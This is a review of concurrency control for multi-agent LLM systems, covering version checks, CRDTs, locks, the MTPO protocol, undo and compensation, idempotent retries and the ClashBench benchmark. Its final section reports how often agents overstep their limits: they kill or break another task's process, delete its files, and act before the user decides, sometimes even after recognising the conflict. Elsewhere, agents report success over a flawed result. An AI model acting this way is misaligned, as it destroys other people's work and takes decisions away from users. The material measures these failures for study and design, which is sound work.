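| a notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| a comparison of the old and new text, compulsory before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| a corrected context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The notice helped mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. With GLM 5.2, agents were right in 17 of 18 cases when they reread it and in 6 of 22 when they did not. A server that refuses a write should therefore include the new text in its reply, or require the agent to fetch it.

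The researchers' system, Concord, corrects the context by replacing the outdated passage, or by removing it and making the agent read the file again. This took fewer tokens than the other three conditions. However, changing earlier text prevents the serving software from reusing its computation for everything after it, and token counts do not include this extra computation. Concord also does not update any summary or plan that the agent has already based on the old passage. The test was small and artificial, and its agents could search and read files but not change them.

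### Keeping every write can make a document worse

Khan designed S-Bus for agents with separate documents, but also tested four agents writing to a single document. The document was an investment portfolio, a patient record or the design of a programming interface.

| One shared document, 90 trials each | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions committed | 53% | 25% |
| Contradictory final documents | 90 (100%) | 77 (85.6%) |
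| Consistent final documents | 0 | 4 |

Without the check, the last write in each round replaces the other three, so a quarter of the contributions survive. With the check, an agent whose write is refused tries again, so more contributions survive. These contributions can conflict. For example, one agent sets the portfolio's share of equities to 65%, another sets it to 60%, and the document ends up containing both figures.

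Khan did not compare GPT-4o-mini's grades for these documents with human ones, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the explanation is plausible. Discarding three quarters of the work didn't help much either, since most of the documents were still contradictory.

The check keeps any agent's contribution from silently disappearing, but it does not resolve conflicts between contributions. Preserving every entry may be enough for a list of observations, but for a portfolio target, somebody has to notice that 65% and 60% cannot both be right and choose one. As with STORM, an agent can receive the newer text and still fail to reconcile it with its own.

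In 600 trials where the agents had separate documents, half with the check and half without, the grader rated every output coherent. So there is no evidence yet that S-Bus improves the finished work, even in the setting it was built for. The grader may also have missed real problems, since it passed every output.

For a single document, Khan recommends that agents take turns. Retrying becomes expensive as the group grows. In a stress test with eight agents, 79% of attempts to write to a shared document failed. If attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding within five is

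1 − 0.79^5 ≈ 69%,

and an agent needs 13 attempts to reach 95%. Each may require new inference.

A language model can also merge the competing versions. Khan tried this on 45 conflicting pairs and ran each merge twice. In two thirds of cases, the two results shared less than 60% of their words. They may still have meant the same thing, but this method is unreliable when the outcome must be predictable. Merging also took a median of 4.4 seconds, compared with 2.4 for a refusal and a retry.

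### Merging without a decision

Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) merge concurrent edits by fixed rules. Each agent can change its own copy without waiting, and copies that have received the same edits become identical, whatever order the edits arrived in. For example, if agents can only add items to a set, and one copy contains {a, b} and the other {b, c}, both contain {a, b, c} after merging.

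For text, a CRDT gives each inserted character a permanent identifier. If two agents insert text at the same place, the identifiers determine the order and both insertions survive. A field that can hold only one value is harder to merge. A common rule keeps the write with the higher clock value and discards the other, so all copies agree but one update is lost. In Khan's example, one agent writes that a system uses PostgreSQL while another writes that it uses DynamoDB. No automatic merge can keep both statements and still describe one system.

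*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tests this approach on code. One agent outlines a small web application and marks the unfinished parts, and up to five others fill them in within the same document. To claim a part, an agent writes its name in a shared table, waits 50 milliseconds and checks whether its name is still there.

Pugachev's proof that only one agent can win a claim assumes that all copies of the table match when the wait ends. But updates took a median of 50 milliseconds to arrive, and one in twenty took 200 or more. Two agents can therefore each find its own name in its copy and start the same work. A longer wait would make this rarer, but only a single store that decides each claim in one indivisible step would rule it out.

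The experiment covered six tasks, each run 50 times in sequence and 50 times in parallel. Every copy converged in all 600 runs, and nobody had to resolve a merge by hand. Working in parallel made a tic-tac-toe game 21.1% faster to produce but an algorithm visualiser 39.4% slower. The three tasks that slowed down also had 82% to 189% more code, so coordination was not the only cause of the slowdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the code, rated the parallel versions 7.7% lower for code quality but 25% higher for performance.

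Code can converge and still fail to compile, for example when a CRDT preserves two declarations of the same variable. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimates that 5–10% had semantic conflicts, but the same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures cannot all describe the same thing, so the true rate is unknown. The parallel dashboards averaged roughly 70 compiler errors each, but the sequential ones had more, so merging was not the main source of errors.

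The study compares parallel with sequential work on the same CRDT, so it cannot show whether a CRDT is better than locks or version checks. A CRDT is a reasonable choice for notes that agents only add to. Lyu and colleagues point out that convergence alone does not guarantee that rules connecting several documents still hold.

### Marking a fact as outdated

A store can keep both the old and new versions of a fact and mark which one is current. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe how their commercial product, MemClaw, does this. An agent can attach a subject, a property and a value to a note, such as "billing service, region, Frankfurt". If a later note gives the same subject and property a different value, the store links it to the earlier note and marks the earlier one as outdated. Searches can then return only active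 notes, while the history remains available.

This works only for properties that the store lists as having a single value. In an early test, the researchers used a property that was not on the list, and the store skipped the comparison without warning. The marking also happens up to about six seconds after the write, so an agent that searches in the meantime may find both facts.

In the main test, the researchers wrote 200 pairs of contradictory facts to the store. It detected only 98 of the contradictions, because a filter for near-duplicates rejected 206 of the 400 writes before they could be compared. "The region is Frankfurt" and "the region is Dublin" are almost the same text, so the filter tends to block the corrections that matter. Repetitive test sentences caused some of the rejections. In the 90 pairs where both writes got through, the store marked the older fact correctly every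 time. Margalit and colleagues propose comparing the structured statements before running the filter.

When the store rejects a correction as a duplicate, the old fact stays marked as current. The agent that wrote the correction receives an error, but it could reasonably conclude that the store already has the new fact.

Choosing the newest fact is also risky when agents are slow. Suppose agent A reads that the region is Frankfurt and spends four minutes writing a summary. Meanwhile, agent B records a move to Dublin. When A saves its summary, still listing Frankfurt, the store marks Dublin as outdated because A's statement is newer. The store should also check which version A read, or record when an agent observed each fact as well as when it wrote the fact down.

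Other designs take the source into account. In one example, *LatticeMind* (2026) ranks an official policy document above an old note about the same approval process, but keeps the note's claim visible as contested. It applies rules first and uses a language model only when they cannot settle the conflict. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise puts a rule-based layer between the agents and the store, partly to stop a claim from gaining credibility merely because several agents have repeated it. That could easily happen in a shared store, where five notes may all come from one stale reading.

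### Locking a page while an agent works on it

Agents can also reconcile the text themselves if nobody else changes it while they work. In *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, Escriva describes how the database company Chroma uses a group of agents to build a wiki from company data and records of coding sessions. An agent may spend several minutes finding and updating the pages relevant to one batch of material.

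An early version used Git to handle conflicts. Escriva examined eight updates that agents had abandoned. They abandoned three after repeated conflicts, four because what they had read was out of date, and one because the agent correctly found that the page needed no change. One agent wrote, "I'll skip updating the root page to avoid further merge conflicts." Rejecting a conflicting update protects the other agent's text, but the rejected update is lost if its author does not try again.

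Chroma now gives an agent an exclusive lock on each page when the agent first reads it. An agent that needs a locked page waits if the agent holding it has an older batch. If the holder has a newer batch, the system interrupts the holder, releases its locks and restarts it later. Agents only ever wait for older batches, so they cannot deadlock by waiting for each other in a circle.

When an agent is interrupted, Chroma keeps every page the agent has finished, because a valid edit takes minutes of inference to reproduce. An ordinary database would undo the agent's changes. When the agent restarts, it has to recognise what it has already done. In one recorded case, an agent found its earlier section on the page and checked the list of sources to confirm that the material was there.

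The drawback is that readers can see a half-finished batch, such as a new page that nothing links to yet. Agents also wait to read pages they will never edit. Chroma tried shared locks for reading, but these led to more interruptions. Agents that then needed to write could not make enough progress, which is consistent with the earlier deadlock example.

Escriva calls the resulting anomalies benign but gives no count of contradictions in the finished wiki. The locks stop other agents from changing a page while one agent reconciles it with new material, but they cannot prevent two pages from contradicting each other if no agent reads both.

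## Two agents repairing one live Kubernetes cluster

Agents that repair a running server cluster have no private copies to work on, so every change takes effect immediately. Lyu and colleagues recorded two agents working on one such cluster at the same time. They also built CoAgent, a system that notifies an agent when someone has changed a fact it relies on and leaves the repair to that agent.

The cluster ran Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of servers. Each program has a deployment, an object that specifies the program's image (its packaged software) and number of replicas (running copies). A canary is a trial deployment that takes a small share of live traffic, so a faulty release affects few users.

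### Two reports of success and a bad image

A faulty update had put the wrong image on the geo, profile and reservation deployments. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo with the same image as geo.

| Time (seconds) | Event | geo's image | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 4.5 | A lists the deployments and finds three with the wrong image | bad | |
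| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | bad | |
| 6.1 | B creates the canary with the image it read | bad | bad |
| 8.2 | A repairs its three deployments | good | bad |
| end | both agents report success | good | bad |

If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the good image. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A's search would have found the canary as a fourth deployment to repair. Instead, their work overlapped and the canary got the bad image. This raised no alarm because the canary had no replicas yet, and the bad image would have reached users only when the next release sent traffic to the canary.

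There is a loop here under the arrow test from the start of the report, because B changed the list of deployments after A had read it, and A changed geo's image after B had read it. This is write skew. The canary is also a phantom, a new object that matches a search A had already run.

Rereading geo just before creating the canary would not have helped B, because A's repair came two seconds later and B would have found the same bad image. A could have found the canary by listing the deployments again before the repair. When A listed them again at the end, it saw the canary but judged it to be outside its task. A version check like STORM's would have made A look again earlier, but A might have dismissed the canary then too.

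### Why separate objects do not help

Developers often try to prevent conflicts by giving each agent different objects to change. A and B already followed that rule, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one. The rule does not cover reads, and B was copying from an object that A was about to change.

Separating the reads as well would have prevented the error, but B cannot copy geo's image without reading geo. The two tasks are not independent by the UT Austin test, so an orchestrator would have to run them one after the other. To apply that test, the orchestrator would need to know in advance which deployments A would change, but finding them was A's task.

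### The same pair of tasks under five protocols

Lyu and colleagues ran the pair without coordination, in sequence, and under three protocols for concurrent work.

| Protocol | Total time (seconds) | Canary's final image | Work repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 31.8 | bad | none |
| MTPO, CoAgent's protocol | 32.8 | good | one field of the canary |
| One agent after the other | 50.2 | good | none |
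| 2PL | 53.1 | good | B's first attempt |
| OCC | 63.7 | good | B's entire first run |

Under 2PL, both agents began with broad reads and took shared locks on everything they read. A's lock covered the whole list of deployments, so B could not add the canary. B's lock covered geo, so A could not repair it. They had deadlocked by about second 16. The system aborted B, which let A make its repairs. B restarted, but its first read had to wait for an exclusive lock that A held until it finished. B spent about 21 seconds waiting and had to redo all its work, so the two agents took slightly longer than if they had run one after the other.

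Under optimistic concurrency control (OCC), both agents ran to the end. B had started by surveying the whole cluster, so its read set included all three deployments that A repaired. A finished first, so B failed the final check and discarded about 32 seconds of work. B could not see from the failure what had changed, so it surveyed the cluster again and rebuilt the canary.

Aborting B at A's first repair would have wasted less time. If that repair came at about second 16 and B's second run took another 32 seconds, the pair would have finished at about second 48, close to the serial time. Lyu and colleagues say that OCC aborts at the first conflict in their main tests, so this run may understate how well it performs.

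Under MTPO, A repaired geo at 15.7 seconds, and CoAgent sent B a notice with the new image. Neither agent stopped. B reread geo, concluded that only the canary's image depended on it, and corrected that field with one command. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's repair, whereas OCC needed about 29 seconds to abort and redo the work. The MTPO run used 20% more tokens than the serial run. Lyu and colleagues describe the first 15 seconds of the MTPO run as identical to the uncoordinated run, but A's repair came at 8.2 seconds in the uncoordinated run, so the two accounts do not quite match.

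### How MTPO enforces an order

MTPO (Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order) numbers the agents at launch. The final result must match what they would have produced by working one after another in that order. In the canary run, A came first, so B should have copied the repaired image, and a single notice to B was enough.

The reverse order would also have been valid. B would then have been right to copy the bad image, and A would have received a notice about the new canary and had to repair it. A had dismissed that canary in the uncoordinated run, so the order chosen at launch may affect how often the repair succeeds.

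CoAgent filters each agent's reads so that the agent sees changes by lower-numbered agents but not by higher-numbered ones, even if those changes are already live. For files and lists of running programs, it saves a copy after every write and lets the agent read the right one. This doesn't work for an arbitrary database query, so running one can disturb other agents' work on a live database. CoAgent undoes the higher-numbered agents' writes, runs the query and notifies those agents, which decide whether to repeat their writes.

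Every write takes effect immediately, so writes can be applied out of launch order. Suppose a deployment has 4 replicas and agent 1 launched first. Agent 2 doubles the number to 8, and then agent 1 adds one replica, which makes 9. The result should be (4 + 1) × 2 = 10, so CoAgent undoes the doubling, applies agent 1's addition and then reapplies the doubling. If agent 2 had set the number to 8 instead of doubling it, CoAgent would record agent 1's late write without applying it, because agent 2's value would overwrite it anyway.

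**Registered inverses.** Before a tool writes, it saves whatever is needed to reverse the write. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves its tables and rows. CoAgent can then reverse the write without asking the model. Once the agent commits, CoAgent deletes the saved material and the write is final.

If an agent changes something that a higher-numbered agent has read, CoAgent adds a notice to the higher-numbered agent's context before that agent's next inference. Lower-numbered agents never get notices about changes made by higher-numbered ones. A notice can reopen the work of an agent that had finished, so a fast agent with a high number may have to wait for slower, lower-numbered agents before it can commit.

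### Why two-way notices never settle

Notifying every agent that has read a changed value can cause problems, as Lyu and colleagues show with two tasks, x ← y/2 for agent A and y ← x/2 for agent B. Suppose x and y both start at 8, and both agents read before either writes.

| Step | Two-way notices | One-way notices, A first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | x = 8, y = 8 | x = 8, y = 8 |
| Both agents write | x = 4, y = 4 | x = 4, y = 4 |
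| Agents respond to notices | x = 2, y = 2 | x = 4, y = 2 |
| Agents respond again | x = 1, y = 1 | finished |
| Agents respond again | x = 0.5, y = 0.5 | |

With two-way notices, each correction makes the other agent's value outdated. The agents keep working but never finish, which is called a livelock. This differs from a deadlock, in which agents wait for each other. If the agents rounded down to whole numbers, they would eventually stop at x = 0 and y = 0, a result that neither serial order gives.

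With one-way notices, B learns that x is now 4 and changes y to 2. A receives no notice about y, because B comes after A in the order. The result is the same as if A had run before B. If A had read y only after B's first write, the filtered read would still have returned 8.

### What the proof assumes

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that the final result is serializable in the launch order. It depends on three assumptions.

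| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Each agent would complete its task if it ran alone from a suitable starting state | an earlier agent's task is to delete geo, so B has nothing to copy |
| Agents use only registered tools that declare what they read and write, and deal with each notice before acting again | a command changes an object that its tool does not declare |
| A notified agent judges correctly whether the change matters, and redoes exactly the actions that depended on the old value | B dismisses the notice about geo |

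Under these assumptions, every read and write can be treated as happening at its agent's place in the launch order. The inverses put late writes in the right place, and the notices do the same for reads, provided the agent responds as if it had read the new value from the start. All the arrows between agents then run from lower numbers to higher ones, so they cannot form a loop.

MTPO's guarantee depends heavily on the third assumption. 2PL and OCC need no such judgement from the model, and they still work if an agent is careless about what has changed. MTPO's guarantee is therefore weaker in practice than "serializable" suggests.

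The proof also covers only the state after all agents have finished and handled their notices. The canary had the bad image under MTPO too, until B corrected it. This was harmless because the canary had no replicas, but a canary that was taking traffic would have exposed users to the bad image for several seconds.

### Results on ten workloads

The main test used ten pairs of tasks, five from a simulated office and five from AIOpsLab, Microsoft Research's collection of cluster faults. Lyu and colleagues ran each pair ten times under each protocol. They counted a run as a failure if it matched neither serial order or if the system aborted the same agent five times in a row.

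| Protocol | Speed relative to serial | Token cost relative to serial | Conflicts and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | about the same | only 13% of runs correct |
| 2PL | 1.04× | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| OCC | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts per run |
| MTPO | 1.4× | 1.15× | correctness within 5% of serial |

Running two agents at once was only about 1.5× as fast as running them one after the other, even without coordination, because each pair had to wait for its slower task. MTPO kept most of that speedup, 2PL kept almost none, and OCC was slower than running the agents in sequence.

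The 13% figure can't be used to estimate how often agents damage a cluster in normal use. The original tasks never compete for the same object, so for each one Lyu and colleagues wrote a second task by hand, designed to conflict with it. They tested only two agents at a time and only one small model, DeepSeek v4 flash.

MTPO's advantage shrinks when conflicts are rare. If only one pair in ten conflicts, and both MTPO and OCC reach 1.5× on the rest, the average speed is about 1.49× for MTPO and 1.41× for OCC. For a team with few conflicts, that difference may not justify building the tools MTPO needs, although OCC would still waste tokens when agents conflict.

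Khan measured lower costs for an optimistic method on other workloads. A form of snapshot isolation with extra checks used about 8% more tokens on one workload. Locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o, and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Locking was thus more expensive than the optimistic method in Khan's tests, the reverse of Lyu and colleagues' result. This fits the view that the better method depends on how often agents conflict. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) mentions ATCC, a system that learns when to switch between locking and optimistic methods.

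In five of the 100 MTPO runs, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues expect better models to reduce this, which is plausible, but longer jobs will also involve more notices. If an agent has a 5% chance of misjudging each important notice, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten notices is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

A harness could reduce the risk by testing the final state, such as by checking that every canary has the same image as its parent. An agent that has already misjudged the change is a poor choice to write that test.

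MTPO also needs tools that declare what they read and write, which `bash` does not do. In CoAgent, a separate agent with read-only access to the cluster builds these tools on request. Over 71 AIOpsLab tasks it built 25 tools, half of them within the first 13 tasks. An agent with these tools solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent using `bash`, and took 20% less time. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to what an agent can infer from the tools about earlier faults. For instance, seeing a tool for listing ports can prompt the agent to check the ports. The gain is a reason to build such tools but is not evidence about concurrency control.

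### Undoing an action can erase later work

Reversing a write is itself a write, so it can cause a lost update. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?* with a file that another writer had changed after an agent edited it.

| Way of undoing the agent's edit | Later change in another paragraph | Later change on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved file | later change lost | later change lost |
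| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | later change kept, agent's edit stays | later change kept, agent's edit stays |
| Merge, using the saved file for comparison | later change kept, agent's edit removed | later change kept, agent's edit stays |

The same problem occurred in a database. After an agent created a table and someone added a row to it, deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared it with the original state would have passed.

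CoAgent avoids this among its own agents by reversing their writes from the highest number to the lowest, but it has no record of changes that bypass its tools. If an engineer edits a deployment by hand, CoAgent could erase that edit when it restores the old configuration. An inverse needs a version check, as an ordinary write does, and if the check fails, someone has to decide what to keep.

Most agent systems cannot undo their changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and state, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Few of those could reverse an action outside the system, such as a payment.

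### Compensation in SagaLLM

Compensation is an old database technique for jobs that run too long to keep everything they use locked. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed it in 1987 under the name saga. A saga divides a job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each step Tᵢ takes effect immediately and has a compensating step Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁ to reverse the earlier steps, starting with the latest.

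*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to language-model agents. In the paper's example, agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel, a train to Cologne, another hotel and a flight home. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the Berlin hotel and then the outbound flight. It also records which steps depend on each other, so it can replan only the affected part of the trip. Cancelling these bookings does not fully restore the original state, because the airline may keep a fee and another traveller may have found the hotel full in the meantime.

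SagaLLM would not have prevented the canary error. Its compensation starts when a step fails or a check rejects the step's result, but here every step succeeded and both agents reported success. Only a check written to catch this error, such as one comparing the canary's image with geo's, would have triggered compensation.

The same limit applies to STRATUS, which repairs faults in short transactions. According to *POLAR* (2026), the STRATUS undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions, and a fault-severity score determines whether a transaction is kept. A canary with no replicas would probably not have affected that score.

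Chang and Geng list isolation between concurrent workflows as a requirement but state that SagaLLM relaxes it. Lyu and colleagues object that SagaLLM has no mechanism to enforce a serial order among several agents. The SagaLLM experiments do not refute this objection and may support it. They cover four planning problems about a family dinner and a wedding, with changes such as a delayed flight, and no agents write to the same live state. They show that saved records can help a model keep track of what has already happened, which is useful but a separate problem from ordering the agents' actions.

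### Actions that have to wait

Compensation also fails if an action cannot be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 agent tools, 203 of which change something. They labelled 115 of those 203 irreversible, including tools that send content to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and a co-author working with AI suggestions agreed with only 75 of the 148 he rated. He rated 67 of the other 73 as harder to reverse than the draft did, so the true share of irreversible tools may be higher. By contrast, all 12 write tools that CoAgent built for Kubernetes had a working inverse, so changes to a cluster's configuration are probably among the easier ones to undo.

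*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that better models and prompts cannot make an action easier to reverse once it has happened, so developers have to change the tools or move irreversible steps later in the job. This is right about actions already taken, although a better model might take fewer wrong ones.

CoAgent blocks actions like sending an email or making a payment until every lower-numbered agent has committed, then notifies the waiting agent that it may go ahead. By then, no lower-numbered agent can change the facts the payment depends on. The highest-numbered agent has to wait for all the others, which could take hours.

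*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) makes the wait depend on the data involved. It groups an agent's related reads and actions into a transaction and handles each action according to whether it can be reversed. In a travel booking, the agent reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, and Atomix registers a way to cancel each one. It holds back the confirmation email and reports it to the agent as queued. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

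A transaction can commit only after the orchestrator has sealed it, meaning that it can add no more reads or actions. Each transaction has a number e, and each resource r has a frontier, the point up to which all earlier work on r has finished. The transaction commits only if

frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r it read or changed.

Atomix also checks whether anything the transaction read has since changed. If so, it aborts the transaction, reverses what it can and tries again. Work on unrelated resources does not have to wait.

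Suppose in the canary example that A searches and makes its repairs in transaction 1, while B reads geo and creates the canary in transaction 2. B creates the canary at once, but transaction 2 has to wait for transaction 1 if the orchestrator knows that A may still change geo. A's repairs make B's reading out of date, so Atomix deletes the canary and B tries again with the good image.

This works only if a single transaction covers both A's search and its repairs. If they were separate transactions, B could commit between them, and A would then repair the deployments it remembered from its search. Atomix would allow the repairs because the search belonged to a transaction that had already finished. Lyu and colleagues note that Atomix does not cover facts an agent carries over in its context.

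Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether the system would send emails when the surrounding work should have been cancelled. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes, including a failed tool, a stale read and a timeout.

| Method | Emails sent that should not have been, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Compensation, as in a saga | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
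| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

All the methods delivered the 500 valid emails. Like Atomix, two other methods blocked every invalid email, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row shows how much the results depend on correct labels. In a separate test, failing to declare some of the resources an action touched caused 66 conflicts in 200 trials.

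In another test, four agents changed the same orders. Locks that agents released between reading and writing prevented almost no violations, with 4.91 per run against 4.97 without locks. In a version where a real model planned each change, optimistic concurrency control prevented all violations but rejected three writes per run with four agents and seven with eight. Atomix had no violations and no waiting in these tests. But the model's planning took only about 0.7 seconds, so the tests are weak evidence about agents that work for minutes.

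Holding back an action works only if the agent can continue without its result. An agent can finish a booking before the confirmation email is sent, but it can't quote a payment reference before the payment is made. A transaction with two irreversible actions can also end half done. If Atomix makes a payment and the email then keeps failing, Atomix can only report that the transaction is incomplete. Preventing this would require the payment and email services to support a joint commit, and most such services don't.

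### Calls that time out after taking effect

As in the earlier third-payment example, a service can carry out a request even though its reply gets lost. An agent that receives only a timeout error may then repeat an irreversible action.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a program that checks the outcome before it retries. After an unclear error, the program looks for the intended result, such as a customer record with the status "active". If it finds the result, it reports success. If the result is clearly missing, it repeats the call, and if the state is unclear, it waits and checks again. Each attempt carries the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise and ignore a repeated request.

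The test ran Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated office tasks at three fault levels, with 25 runs for each combination. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the service had received them.

| High fault level | Simple retry | Check before retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Customer task: runs with duplicate actions | 72% | 20% |
| Customer task: final state correct | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice task: runs with duplicate actions | 76% | 20% |
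| Invoice task: final state correct | 96% | 100% |

The customer task required exactly one welcome message, but the published definition of success covers only the customer's status and activation date, so an agent could pass after sending two. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because the prompt for the simple version included instructions to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys.

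In a separate run of the customer task at the middle fault level, checking without retrying succeeded in about 80% of cases and produced duplicates in 20%. Checking and then retrying succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. The difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that the check provides most of the benefit and that retrying adds its own risks. Atomix also helped with this kind of fault. When 10% of calls failed after taking effect but before returning a reply, agents completed 63% of a set of shop tasks cleanly with Atomix and 30% without it, though each figure comes from only 30 tasks.

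The remaining duplicates probably occur because the check can return stale data. If a service takes a few seconds to show a new record, the program may miss it and create it again. Waiting longer makes this less likely but delays every real retry. A key that the service checks is safer, because the service can compare it with its own record of completed requests. However, the key only prevents duplicates within that service. *When AI Agents Commit* notes that such techniques handle duplicate delivery but cannot guarantee that an action spanning different systems happens exactly once.

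Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. If agent A's payment request times out and the orchestrator gives the job to agent B, B's request will have a different key, and the service will treat it as a new payment. When several agents share a job, the key should instead identify the payment itself, like the fixed identifier in Zhu and Wang's protocol, so that any agent that takes over can reuse it.

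## Agents that break another task's lock

A lock makes an agent wait only if the agent cannot remove it or chooses not to. An agent with a terminal can usually delete a lock file or stop the process that holds a lock, and some of Cursor's agents wrote to their shared file without taking its lock. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, September 2026) measures how often agents displace another task. The benchmark starts one task, lets it take hold of a resource, and then asks an agent to do a second task that needs the same resource.

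One paper calls this failure destructive resource preemption. In its opening example, agent A has just finished downloading a large dataset when agent B tries to install a package and finds the disk full. B empties the Downloads folder, and A has to download everything again. This can happen without a stale read. B may have listed the folder a second earlier and seen what it was about to delete, in which case a version check would have allowed the deletion even though B had no right to delete A's file.

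### How the benchmark creates a conflict

ClashBench has 268 cases covering 55 types of resource. In 248 of them the resource belongs to a computer, such as a network port, a database lock or GPU memory. The other 20 are everyday conflicts over things like meeting rooms and calendars. Some resources have a capacity. If the running task A occupies C_A, the new task B needs C_B, and the whole resource is C_R, the tasks conflict when

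C_A + C_B > C_R.

An exclusive lock or a port cannot be divided, so the tasks conflict whenever both claim it.

Each case runs in its own container. Task A starts first and does measurable work. The agent is then asked to do task B and has permission to inspect, change or stop A, but its permissions do not show who owns A. Xie and colleagues expect a good agent to look first for a way to finish B without interfering with A. If there is none, the agent should explain the conflict and let the user decide.

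A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, built the cases. Because it could easily have produced tasks that failed for unrelated reasons, the researchers kept only the cases that passed four checks.

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| B succeeds when the resource is free | B is broken |
| A starts, stays healthy and demonstrably holds the resource | A is broken or idle |
| The same B fails, stalls or runs too slowly while A holds the resource | there is no real conflict |
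| The same B succeeds again after A lets go | something else was blocking B |

A trial run with an agent then had to produce a complete log and valid grades, with the grading files hidden from the agent. The model had up to five rounds to repair cases that failed.

The main measure is the successful preemption rate, the share of runs in which B succeeds and A fails its health check. Fixed programs check both outcomes. The deliberate interference rate is the share of runs in which the agent intentionally acted against A's hold on the resource, whether or not that worked. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, classifies each run from its full log and cites evidence from it. A run counts only towards the interference rate if the agent tries to kill A and fails, and only towards the preemption rate if the agent finishes B but damages A by accident.

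### How often the running task failed

Xie and colleagues tested 30 combinations of 17 models and three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode). Without any special instruction, 44.5% of runs ended with task B complete and task A broken.

| Type of conflict | Example | Deliberate interference | Successful preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name collision | a port or fixed file path | 84.0% | 48.6% |
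| Passive overwrite | a shared settings file | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| Lease or lock | a database or deployment lock | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Quota exhaustion | disk space, GPU memory | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Elastic capacity | processor time, bandwidth | 27.3% | 13.9% |
| All cases | | 57.1% | 44.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code had the lowest preemption rate, 25.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max in the same harness had the highest, 61.2%. Of the 268 cases, 203 ended in preemption at least once, so a few odd cases do not explain the average.

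Locks are the only category in which running tasks failed more often than agents deliberately interfered. The gap is wider for some of the more careful agents. Claude Sonnet 5 deliberately interfered in 21.6% of its lock cases, but 35.1% ended in preemption, so in at least 13.5% of cases the running task failed without interference that the judge considered deliberate. The judge may have missed some deliberate interference, but an agent can also break a locked job without touching the lock, by writing to the protected file through a program that doesn't check for locks.

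The 44.5% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work, because every case contains a conflict by design. Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test. Most results also come from a single run per case and setting, which is enough to average over thousands of runs but not to compare two models closely.

### Agents that saw the conflict and went ahead

Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they interfered anyway. They interfered in 36.1% of runs where they had not recognised it. Better detection would therefore not solve the problem by itself. The difference in rates doesn't mean that recognition encourages interference, because an agent can hardly set out to stop a process it hasn't noticed.

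In runs where the agent reported the conflict to the user, it interfered before the user could decide 65.6% of the time and stopped to let the user decide 19.4% of the time.

Xie and colleagues told agents that the container was shared and asked them to avoid affecting existing processes or workloads. Successful preemption fell by about 6 percentage points, to 38.2%, so only a small part of the behaviour comes from the assumption, arguably reasonable for an agent alone in a container, that nothing there matters to anyone else. Telling agents instead that they could kill local processes if necessary raised the rate by about 6 points. Neither instruction much changed how often agents recognised the conflict.

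Models varied widely around the average. In Claude Code, the protective instruction reduced Claude Sonnet 5's deliberate interference over locks from 22% to zero, while DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed at 51%. Sonnet 5 still finished the new task at the running task's expense in 16% of the lock cases, which shows that an agent can do damage without meaning to if nothing at the resource stops it.

Prompt wording had a stronger effect in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of harmless requests that tempt an agent to do more than the user approved. Removing the statement of consent from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of unapproved actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Every task in that benchmark can be completed without unapproved actions. In ClashBench, the normal way to finish B is blocked, and in the everyday cases the two tasks cannot both succeed. An instruction to protect A therefore conflicts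 with the request, which may be why it works less well there.

The harness seems to matter too. When the same model was given the same case in Claude Code and in OpenCode, its decision to interfere differed in 17.9% of comparisons, although the average interference rates were only 1.5 points apart. In one conflict over a socket (a communication channel between programs), the agent in Claude Code refused to stop the running process without authorisation, while the agent in OpenCode stopped it. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because a model can also decide differently in two runs of the same harness.

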